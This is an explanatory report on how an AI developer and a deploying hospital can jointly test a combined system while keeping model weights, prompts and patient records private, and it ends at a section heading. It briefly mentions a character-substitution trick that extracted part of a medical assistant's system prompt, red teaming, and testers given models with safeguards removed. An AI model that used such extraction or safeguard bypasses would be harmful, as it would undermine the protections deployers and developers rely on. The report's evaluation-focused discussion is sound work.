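# Testing an AI system jointly when its developer and its deployer each keep parts private

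## What each side keeps private, and why the parts must be tested together

Many AI products combine parts that belong to different organisations. One company trains a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns it has learned in a great deal of other text. A bank, law firm or hospital then builds a service on that model, adding its own instructions, documents, software tools and records about the people it serves. When the service gives users a wrong answer, the error may come from the model, from what the second organisation added, or from how the two interact.

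Testing such a product as a whole requires running all its parts at the same time, which is difficult when neither organisation wants to show its part to the other. Researchers and companies have proposed several solutions, ranging from ordinary contracts to special hardware and cryptography. They disagree about how much to trust each solution, and about how much a test can establish when nobody is allowed to see everything.

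The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model. The *deployer* is the organisation that builds the model into a product or service and runs it for users. (The EU's AI Act splits the deployer's role between a "provider" who builds a system and a "deployer" who uses it; a hospital that builds its own assistant may be both.) The *evaluator* designs, runs or grades the test, and is sometimes an outside firm or a public body but often the developer or the deployer itself. The *combined system* is the model together with everything the deployer has put around it. A test has *mutual privacy* if neither side learns the other's private assets from it, only the result they agreed to share.

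### What each party holds

The developer's most valuable asset is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for it, and can also retrain it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and says another company might override that training. The developer therefore guards the weights both as property and for safety. It also keeps private the inference code, which runs the model and turns a request into an answer, and the built-in filters that block certain requests or replies. The code is a trade secret because it affects how cheaply the company can serve its customers. The filters are kept private because attackers who know the rules can evade them more easily.

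The first thing the deployer keeps private is its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model ahead of each user's message. The prompt may contain months of work and often sets out what the product must refuse. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, warn that revealing safety-related instructions could help attackers tailor their prompts to get round them. At Duke University's health system, a security review of Scout, an assistant that searches patient records, found that a character-substitution trick could make it reveal more of its instructions than its builders intended. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, report that Duke resolved this problem before opening the tool to more than 8,000 accounts.

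The same review asked whether patient information could leave Duke or cross from one patient to another. Privacy law makes patient records the hardest of the deployer's assets to share, and removing names does not fully solve the problem. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used de-identified notes from 5,000 hospital admissions in *OmitEHR*. They released their code but not the notes, because the notes may still contain protected health information.

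Test cases also need to stay private because a developer that sees the questions may include them in its next model's training data, on purpose or by accident. A high score may then reflect memorization. An outside evaluator has the same concern about its own questions, and it also needs to know which model and settings produced a result before it can vouch for the result.

Neither company can easily make up for what the other keeps private. Williams and colleagues note that firms that modify another firm's model may lack the information to find the risks they have added, and that the developer is unlikely to foresee every modification its customers make.

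### A hospital and its discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant that drafts discharge summaries, which record what happened during a patient's stay and what should follow. The hospital does not have the model's weights, so it sends each request to the developer's interface, along with its system prompt and the patient's notes, and gets a draft back. A checker, a separate hospital program, then compares the draft with the record and flags anything missing before a doctor signs.

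Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, describe a system at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 through a private connection to Microsoft's cloud. Reviewing physicians would have signed eight of the nine test summaries, five of them only after minor changes. Nine cases are very few, and GPT-4 is an old model. The paper is more useful for describing a fault that neither the hosted model nor the hospital's notes would show alone. The model's default content filter classified some of the clinical language as violent and blocked the prompts, so no summary came back. The notes had nothing wrong with them, and a filter that blocks violent language may be sensible in a public chatbot. The team avoided the problem by deploying its own filter settings.

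A missing fact is harder to notice than that fault was. Lin and colleagues cite a clinical evaluation of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch academic hospital, reports that 20 of the AI drafts (6.8%) scored two or less out of five for completeness, and that five of those 20 were missing medication details. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial products that write up medical consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes, with allergy and medication information among the main problem areas. Those products had no patient record to draw on, so a hospital's own assistant may well do better.

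### Why two separate tests do not settle the combined rate

Take 10,000 discharges of patients who have a drug allergy. The developer tests the model and finds that its drafts omit the allergy in 10% of cases, which would be 1,000 discharges. The hospital tests its checker separately: it deletes the allergy from a good summary for each patient, and finds that the checker would miss the deletion in 5% of cases, or 500. (The rates are round figures for the sake of the arithmetic.)

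An omission gets past the checker only when both parts fail on the same discharge. The two test results leave open how often that happens. If the 500 records that defeat the checker all lie among the 1,000 on which the model fails, the combined failure rate is 5%. If none of them do, it is zero. Write *p* for the model's failure rate, *q* for the checker's and *r* for the rate at which both fail. Then

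max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ *r* ≤ min(*p*, *q*),

which here means that *r* lies anywhere from 0 to 0.05. The tempting figure is 10% × 5% = 0.5%, and it holds only if the two failures are independent: knowing that the model failed on a record would have to say nothing about whether the checker will fail on it too. In patients, the range runs from none to 500, with 50 under independence.

It takes little dependence to move the answer. With ρ for the correlation between the two failures,

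*r* = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1−*p*)*q*(1−*q*)) ≈ 0.005 + 0.065ρ.

A correlation of 0.15, which most people would call weak, already gives a rate of about 1.5%, three times the independent figure.

If the hospital had tested its checker on omissions the model really makes, instead of deletions it planted itself, 5% would be the miss rate among genuine omissions, and multiplying the two rates would be correct. But collecting those omissions requires running the model on the hospital's records, which is already a joint test. The result could also become outdated when the model changes. A new version could omit allergies at the same 10% rate but for different patients, which would change the overlap without changing either separate score.

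### Why both parts may fail on the same records

An electronic record may include an allergy in its coded allergy list or only in one sentence of a nurse's note. If the allergy is only in the note, a checker that uses the coded list cannot detect that a draft omits it. The model is also probably more likely to omit an allergy mentioned in a single sentence of a long file than one entered under the heading "Allergies". Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, examined the records of 223 patients at a Madrid hospital and found five whose drug allergies appeared only in free text. They warn that such entries may never trigger an automatic alert.

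Five in 223 is only about 2%. Suppose that the same share of the 10,000 discharges, 200 of them, are of this kind, and that both parts do badly on them. Suppose also that the two parts' failures are independent within each group of records.

| Where the allergy appears | Discharges | Model omits it | Checker would miss the omission | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in free text | 200 | 160 | 150 | 120 |
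| In the coded list | 9,800 | 840 | 350 | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 150 |

The totals for each part are still 10% and 5%, but the combined rate is 1.5%. 80% of the dangerous cases come from 2% of the records.

Records that never arrive have the same effect. In the Madrid study, 36 patients had their allergy on file only in the separate system that family doctors use. If the hospital's software does not fetch that file, neither the model nor the checker receives it. One patient in the study was given amoxicillin because the electronic record did not contain the allergy, and went into anaphylactic shock.

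Errors are more likely to overlap if the checker is also a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. The study used older models and exam questions, so the 60% figure does not carry over to discharge summaries. Still, buying the checker from another supplier may reduce the overlap less than a hospital would hope. Using a different type of checker may not be enough either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of grading model.

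AI checkers are also weak at spotting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight designs of AI checker on pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with a planted error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the two apart when the error was added or altered text, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Listing the facts first and then looking for each one in the note worked better, but even the more sensitive version of this method caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission. A checker that misses only 5% is very good by comparison.

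The model and the checker can also fail on the same records less often than chance would predict. For example, a checker that searches the free text for allergies might do best where the model does worst. But to build such a checker deliberately, the hospital would need to know where the model fails on records like its own.

### What research on divided control adds

Neumann and Singh use *cascade* to describe how effects build up as one component passes its output to the next. Their example is a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classification service labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a reply to match that label. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. Neumann and Singh argue more broadly that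 each party can typically see and control only the parts it manages, so usually nobody observes the whole system. They also argue that publishing a model's weights would leave the surrounding software just as hidden.

The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, so it cannot show how common such failures are. It does point out that a test of the finished application can show that something went wrong without showing which component caused it. The hospital can measure the combined failure rate by counting bad summaries at the end, but to decide who has to fix what, somebody must look at the steps in between, which belong to different owners.

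*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements, though on much simpler systems. The first study concerns explanations of a system's decisions, such as those of a hiring tool that relies on other firms' services to process résumés. Each firm explains its own component by estimating how small changes to the input would change the output, and the last firm in the chain combines these explanations. Hopkins and colleagues compared the combined explanation with one computed by a single party with access to everything. They proved that in a straight chain the error can grow exponentially with the number of links. In simulations with small neural networks, the two explanations differed more as the chain became longer or wider, and rejected applicants who followed the combined one would have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. The last firm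 could avoid much of this error by querying the other services directly, but that can take hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation, and Hopkins and colleagues assume it would rarely be worthwhile for the firm.

The second study tested whether a property built into a model survives when another party adapts it. The team trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds, with a fairness constraint on the original models meant to keep the picture's background from affecting the answer. They then retrained the final layer under separate constraints, as a customer might. The customer could undo the original constraint, but the stronger it had been, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that the adapted models could reach. The original choice of constraint mattered more than the customer's.

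Both results undermine the idea that each side could test its own part and exchange certificates with the other. Accounts of separate parts became less accurate when combined, and a property that held for the original model did not reliably hold after adaptation. Neither result quantifies the hospital's risk, because the hospital does not retrain its model and bird pictures are very different from discharge summaries.

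### Five ways to run the test

The hospital can already run one kind of joint test by sending its own records through the interface and counting the omissions that the checker misses. This sends its notes and test cases to the developer's servers, and the hospital does not see which filters were used to produce the answers. The arrangement is called *structured access*, in which a developer lets others use a model through an interface, under set rules, without giving them the model itself. A contract may add *zero data retention*, a promise by the provider not to store the prompts and answers it processes.

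The alternatives either move the private parts elsewhere or hide them. In *third-party escrow*, a body that both sides trust receives both private parts and tests them together. In *federated evaluation*, the model or a test program goes to each data holder, and only results come back. A *secure enclave* is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator can't read its contents. *Secure multi-party computation* is a family of cryptographic methods that let the parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. Under all five methods, both sides learn the agreed result, which can reveal private information if it is detailed enough.

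| Arrangement | Who sees the weights | Who sees the deployer's prompt, records and tests | Whom the developer must trust | Whom the deployer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access under contract | Developer only | Deployer; the developer's servers process whatever the deployer sends | The deployer, not to misuse the interface or copy the model's behaviour through it | The developer and its cloud host, to keep their promises on storage and use |
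| Third-party escrow | Developer and third party | Deployer and third party | The third party's honesty and security | The same third party |
| Federated evaluation | Developer; also the deployer, if the model travels unprotected | Deployer only | The deployer, not to copy the model | Whoever wrote the incoming program, not to smuggle data out with the results |
| Secure enclave | Developer only, if the protection holds | Deployer only, if the protection holds | The chip maker, and the software inside the enclave | The same chip maker and software |
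| Secure multi-party computation | Developer only | Deployer only | The cryptography and its software; in some schemes, also that the other participants follow the rules or do not collude | The same |

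## Access through interfaces and contracts

A hospital that builds its assistant on a hosted model already has a connection to the model and a contract with the company that runs it. There is a strong case that most testing needs nothing more. The test uses the same connection as the live product, so the hospital can measure the model, the developer's filters, its own prompt and its checker running together as they will in use. It can also test with its tools working and in conversations of fifty turns. It doesn't have to buy special hardware or wait for it to be developed.

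The added privacy risk may also be small. Once the assistant is in use, the developer's servers will process the notes of every discharged patient. A test on 1,000 past discharges sends the same kind of notes to the same servers, so a hospital that finds the test too risky should probably not launch the product either. This argument is weaker for a hospital that is still comparing suppliers and may sign with none of them. It also doesn't cover test questions that the hospital wants to keep secret and reuse.

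Testing through the interface also shows whether the model and the checker fail independently, which two separate tests cannot show, and it doesn't require access to the weights. Suppose the hospital runs 1,000 past discharges of patients with drug allergies, and 15 omissions get past the checker. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is between about 0.8% and 2.5%, which is high enough to reject the 0.5% expected if failures were independent.

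### How a deployer runs the test

The developer and the hospital first agree on a contract. The developer typically promises to keep the hospital's material confidential and not to train on it, and may also agree to zero data retention. The hospital typically promises not to use the model's answers to build a competing model.

The hospital then records the settings and pins the model version by requesting a particular dated release instead of whatever the developer currently serves under the model's general name. Otherwise, a change in the score could come from a change in the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that others can repeat an outside evaluator's test only if they can still access the same version after the developer has replaced it.

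The hospital draws the test cases from its own records, so it can deliberately include many difficult ones, such as patients whose allergy appears only in a nurse's note. It sends each case through the whole product several times because a language model may answer the same request differently on each run. The checker then runs, and doctors grade the results against an answer key that never leaves the hospital. When the developer retires the version, the hospital repeats the test on the new one and compares the two sets of results case by case.

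The developer never sees the checker, the answer key or the score, but it receives the system prompt and every document that the assistant gives the model, at least during processing. The hospital does not see the weights, the inference code or the filter rules. It may learn about a filter only by triggering it, as Imperial College Healthcare did when the default filter blocked its clinical notes.

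The hospital has to trust that a version name keeps referring to the same system, because the developer could change the filters or the serving software without changing the name. The hospital can partly check this by rerunning a few hundred fixed questions every week. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest that something had changed, but wouldn't show what. Zero data retention makes the cause harder to find because the developer has no stored requests to examine.

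### Can anyone check a promise not to keep data?

The main objection to relying on contracts is that the hospital cannot inspect the developer's storage. If the developer breaks its promise not to keep prompts, or a thief copies them on arrival, the hospital may never find out, and its right to sue is of little use if it doesn't know about the breach.

*Canary tokens*, fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them, can catch some of these cases. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Dragos planted them in two million prompts to AI services. They found three breached providers, stolen prompts and zero-retention settings that had been ignored. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), each prompt sent between July and November carried its own web links and login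 credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. If anyone tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt it had come from.

All three providers learned of the break-ins from Dragos, although the earliest dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, and they tried some of the keys within hours. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

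A zero-retention setting did not prevent this, because someone already inside the system can read prompts as they arrive. The setting limits how much a later thief can find in storage. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the research, reports that some stolen requests carried the zero-retention flag. It also describes leaks that needed no break-in. On one marketplace, each request went to the cheapest seller, who could read and keep the prompt. A Chinese laboratory's systems extracted links from more than half the prompts sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. The developer MiniMax separately admitted that its security monitoring had logged links from zero-retention requests and opened some of them. It said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders in the requests it checked.

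The study covered widely used services, including hosting companies, resellers and some large American providers. All three break-ins were at hosting companies, which Dragos did not name. At some of the large American providers, the researchers recorded only that something had reopened the planted links after the request, which is not evidence of theft. The findings don't apply directly to a dedicated connection under a negotiated contract, like Imperial's private link to Microsoft's cloud. But they give a hospital a reason to buy from the company that runs the model, because a request sent through an intermediary may pass through several firms that can each read all of it.

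Deployers have lost user data in this way. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an incident at a model host that exposed some conversations between an AI assistant and users of Notion, a note-taking program. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI told customers that prompts from June and July had leaked.

Canaries can prove that a leak happened, but silence proves much less. If a provider leaks a fraction *f* of requests, and thieves try a fraction *u* of the keys they find, the chance that *n* planted prompts raise at least one alarm is

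1 − (1 − *fu*)ⁿ,

assuming that leaks strike requests independently. Take a provider that leaks one request in 1,000 to thieves who try one key in ten. The researchers would need about 30,000 planted prompts for a 95% chance of an alarm. Leaks confined to short windows are harder still to catch, because the prompts have to arrive at the right time. And if a provider quietly stores everything and nobody ever touches the keys, *u* is zero and no number of canaries will reveal it.

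Detecting violations helps enforce contracts. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many model hosts, responded within days. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it dropped three hosts and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which hosts offer particular models), some only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. It also began adapting the canary method for continuous use and now requires hosts to pass a check before they regain zero-retention status.

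Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says the three were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala had received most of its traffic from OpenRouter, and that traffic stopped after 11 November. Phala runs models only in secure enclaves, which should give customers technical evidence that it keeps its zero-retention promise. However, it had left the breached server in a mode that bypassed this protection.

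A direct contract with zero retention and regular canaries seems a reasonable basis for testing with notes that the hospital will send to the developer every day anyway, but it is a poor basis for testing with material that a single undetected leak would ruin, such as a secret set of test questions meant to last for years.

### From structured access to access levels

In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane proposed structured access as a middle course between releasing a powerful model's weights and keeping the model in-house. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside researchers in 2023, and the debate shifted to how much an interface should let those researchers do.

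Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they get. With *black-box* access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access also lets evaluators examine the model's internal activity and retrain it. A developer can offer some of this deeper access through an interface without handing over the weights. Some evaluators get no time with the model before release, while others get more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

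Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels, which they link to phrases in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The last column below applies the levels to the hospital.

| Level | Model access | Information | Suggested use | Value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | It already has this model access as a customer |
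| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Models with a significant jump in capability | The information would help a lot, the view of the internals only a little |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results | Little; this level is for outside evaluators |

Outside evaluators need the deeper levels of access because they want to know whether a model could ever do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon. A thousand failed attempts to get that help do not show that the model can't give it. Looking inside the model or retraining it may reveal an ability that prompts miss. The hospital instead wants to know how often its product fails on ordinary records, and running a sample of them is a good way to find out.

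An evaluator may ask for a version of the model that never refuses, because the developer's filters can hide what the model is able to do. But the hospital needs the filters switched on exactly as they will be in daily use, since they are part of the combined system.

The hospital lacks useful information, such as which filters are active, how the developer has configured the service, and what the developer's own tests found. Charnock and colleagues treat information as separate from model access, so a developer could give a deployer AL2 information with only AL1 access to the model. Next-word probabilities would also be useful in a few places. For example, if the assistant has to say whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, the hospital could read the probability of "yes" instead of estimating it by asking a hundred times. But developers have a reason to limit access to these probabilities,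 because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published practice and discussions with experts, not on an experiment comparing what evaluators find at each level. They argue that developers can probably manage the added security risks with measures already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. These measures also need checking, as the canary study illustrates.

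### The RUSI study of access risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine those security risks in more detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, with support from Google. It draws on three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and on individual consultations. The 39 experts who took part included evaluators, security specialists and people from leading AI developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

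The study sorts the dangers of outside access into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that persists when it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate how severe each danger is for six kinds of access, from ordinary queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. They then propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow familiar security principles, such as granting only the access a task requires, setting an end date for that access, and assuming that someone will eventually break in.

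More broadly, they recommend that developers and evaluators adopt common terms and access tiers, agree on shared standards for secure access, and revise both as threats and testing methods change. Common tiers could save much negotiation, since an evaluator working with several developers would not have to redefine "grey-box" in every contract.

Even with the simplest access, someone could steal the key, the secret code that identifies a customer to an interface. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) describes such a theft from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A hospital could limit the loss from a stolen key by creating a separate one for each test, with a spending cap and an expiry date.

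Workshop participants assigned the severity ratings using their own judgement, and Hurel and colleagues expect the ratings to change. The study also leaves out models with downloadable weights, models with niche applications and testing by government regulators. Its categories mostly describe what a developer could lose, so a hospital would need a second matrix covering what could happen to its prompts and patient records at the developer, the cloud host and any reseller in between.

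### When the owner runs an outsider's code

Some tests need material that its owner will not expose even through an interface. An outsider can instead write a program, and the owner can review, approve and run it, and return only the result. OpenMined, a non-profit, builds software for this purpose. Outside researchers used it to study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion in trials under the Christchurch Call, an initiative against terrorist content online that New Zealand and France launched after the 2019 mosque attacks. The researchers did not take away copies of the companies' data.

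EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to apply the method to a language model's private training data. The outside evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real dataset but none of its contents. The evaluator wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it for review. EleutherAI approved the program, ran it on more than 200,000 documents, inspected the results and released a summary without the documents.

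The program searched documents for three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones. It ranked documents by how often they contained a search term, giving more weight to terms that are rare in other documents. It worked fairly well for the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, finding 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it returned were relevant. For RSV, a common respiratory virus, it found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of those it returned were relevant. The results for influenza were similar, with 57% of the relevant documents found and 21% of the returned documents relevant.

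EleutherAI could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant. Nobody would have a list of the relevant documents in an ordinary dataset, and the evaluator could not read the documents to see what the program had missed. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well their method works before running it on hidden data, and suggests that owners might release small samples afterwards.

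A developer or an outside evaluator could use the same procedure at the hospital by sending a short program that counts missing allergies in stored drafts. The hospital's staff could read the program, run it and report one number, and the records would stay where they are. But this works only for drafts that already exist. If the program has to call the developer's model to write new ones, the patients' notes would still go to the developer's servers.

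The outsider must also trust the owner to run the approved program honestly and on the right data. EleutherAI says future versions of the software should address this problem. An owner could remove embarrassing documents before running the program and return an equally convincing summary.

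## Giving both halves to a trusted third party

An owner who runs a test alone can leave out unfavorable records without disclosing it. One remedy is third-party escrow, in which a body that both sides trust runs the test instead.

To software buyers, *escrow* already means that a supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A hospital might want the same arrangement for a model's weights, so that it could keep using its assistant if the developer went out of business. That agent only has to keep the deposit safe and can leave it encrypted for years, whereas an intermediary that tests the combined system has to open and run both sides' material without passing either side's part to the other.

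### What a reader of transcripts can find

Suppose again that 15 of 1,000 test discharges have an omission that the checker misses. A sealed computation could return the number 15 without anyone seeing a patient's notes, while an intermediary could open the 15 cases and look for the causes. It might find that in nine cases the allergy appeared only in a nurse's note, in four the hospital's software had cut the file short before the model received it, and in two the developer's filter had removed a paragraph. The developer would have to fix its filter, the hospital would have to fix its software, and both could work on the other nine cases.

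A sealed program could sort failures into categories too, but somebody would have to write the categories in advance. Few hospitals would have thought to include one for a content filter blocking clinical notes, which happened at Imperial College Healthcare.

An intermediary can also compare suppliers. Say it runs the same 1,000 discharges through assistants built on two developers' models, and the first lets 15 omissions through while the second lets through 25. If the suppliers were equally good, a gap that large between the totals would arise by chance about 11% of the time. But the intermediary also knows which patients the omissions concern. If both suppliers failed on the same ten patients, then only the first failed on another 5 and only the second failed on another 15. Equally good suppliers would split 20 patients that unevenly only about 4% of the time. The evidence is stronger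 because this comparison leaves out the patients on whom both suppliers failed.

A hospital with an account at each developer could do this calculation itself. An intermediary could do it for fifty hospitals, and wouldn't have to justify a purchase of its own. It can also be held responsible, because a court can question its staff and another expert can regrade its transcripts.

### How the hospital's test would run

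The three parties first sign agreements that name the people who may see each asset, set an end date and settle who pays if something leaks. The hospital also needs a legal basis for sharing patients' notes.

They then choose between transfer and hosted access. With transfer, the developer copies its weights and inference code to the intermediary's machines, and the hospital sends its prompt, checker and records there, so neither receives anything from the other. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and gives the intermediary a key to its interface. This is far simpler, but the prompt and notes pass through the developer's servers, so the hospital gains an independent tester but no extra privacy from the developer.

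The intermediary designs the test. It should draw the records itself from a larger pool, because a hospital eager to launch might pick easy ones. It should also fix the model version and the pass mark before it sees any results. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends that evaluators access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, guardrails and filters. Two doctors then grade each summary separately, and a third settles their disagreements.

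The hospital receives the failure rate and the failed cases, which come from its own records. The developer receives a description of what its model did wrong, with invented patients in place of real ones. Even this description can reveal part of the hospital's prompt, for example if it says that the model stops following a rule about penicillin halfway through a long prompt. Each side therefore needs to be able to remove its own secrets from the other's report, but not to change the score.

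Finally, the intermediary gives up its access and deletes what it holds. Deletion conflicts with the main reason for using an intermediary, because if the assistant harms a patient six months later, investigators will want the transcripts that the hospital asked the intermediary to delete. As one compromise, the intermediary could return the transcripts to the hospital and keep only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the transcripts.

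### What governments and testing firms have tried

The closest real cases are a US government pilot called ARIA, a Singapore trial that paired deployers with testing firms, and tests of unreleased models by American and British government bodies. No tester in these cases is known to have held both a developer's secret weights and a deployer's private material.

| Tester | Held the weights? | Access | Real user data |
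|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA (US) | No | An interface to each finished application, with a written description of its parts | None; volunteers' test conversations only |
| Testing firms in Singapore's pilot | None reported | An interface, exported inputs and outputs, or a test copy of the application | In some cases, with identifying details removed |
| US government testing centre | Not disclosed | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | None reported |
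| UK AI Security Institute | None reported | Models before release, with non-public tools and details of safeguards | None reported |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs ARIA. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1 (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each participant signed a data transfer agreement, connected its application to a standard chat program, and uploaded credentials that let NIST use it (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024, *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*). The rules barred NIST from doing anything else on the participant's computers. Participants also had to name the underlying model and describe their data, their safeguards and their changes to the model.

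NIST avoided using personal data by testing harmless stand-in applications. One chatbot had to avoid revealing the endings of television series, in place of private information. Another planned meals around users' allergies and diets, and a third gave travel advice. NIST tested each application with scripted prompts, with volunteers who used it normally, and with *red teaming*, in which people try to make a system break its rules.

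Risk scores depended heavily on the test method. NIST (2025) scored risk from 0 to 10, and one meal planner got 6.30 on scripted prompts, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in ordinary use. The pilot was too small to support many conclusions about meal planners, but an intermediary using only one of these methods would have reported a very different level of risk depending on which it chose. The seven annotators who reviewed 508 conversations also could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. They answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 judgements they made on this question without calibration.

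Singapore's trial used working products and some real records. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists 17 deployers, each working with one or two of 16 testing firms. The rules required an outside tester to test the whole application, which had to be live or about to go live.

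One of the deployers was Changi General Hospital. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes the hospital's assistant, which uses a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude to summarise colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommend follow-up in line with clinical guidelines. SoftServe, a consulting firm, tested it in a restricted environment on about 100 anonymised reports, using correct answers supplied by medical specialists. SoftServe checked eight extracted facts separately from the final recommendation and found that the recommendation was sometimes right even though a fact behind it was wrong, an error that a test of the recommendations alone would have missed.

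The work took the two teams about 30 hours. The hospital changed its prompt slightly to make the facts easier to check, so the system SoftServe tested was not quite the one doctors used. The error rates are confidential, and the case study describes no role for Anthropic in the test. The sample was also small. Even with a perfect score on 100 reports, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

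Other pairs in the pilot typically spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases. According to the AI Verify Foundation, confidentiality, security and privacy rules restricted some testers' access to data, system prompts and even the application itself. Even with an outside tester, deployers were evidently unwilling to show everything. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from the UK's technology department, DSIT, also lists access to information among the market's main challenges.

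The pilot's successor gives the government less access to the secrets. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the testing firm runs every test, in its own environment or the deployer's, and only the firm and the deployer see the results unless they agree to share them. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). One was a second product from Changi General Hospital, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment guidelines and doses. In its own trials, Britain's medicines regulator also left all the testing and analysis to the participating companies, though it helped shape the hypotheses and advised on how to test them, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*.

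Government institutes get much deeper access, but only to the developer's half. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, a way to switch safeguards on and off, an interface for retraining the model, and regular talks with the developer's technical staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it tools and details of safeguards that they do not publish, according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. So developers will share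 private material with a body they trust. But these institutes look for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a firm that tests discharge summaries probably could not expect the same access.

### Theft, deletion and divided loyalties

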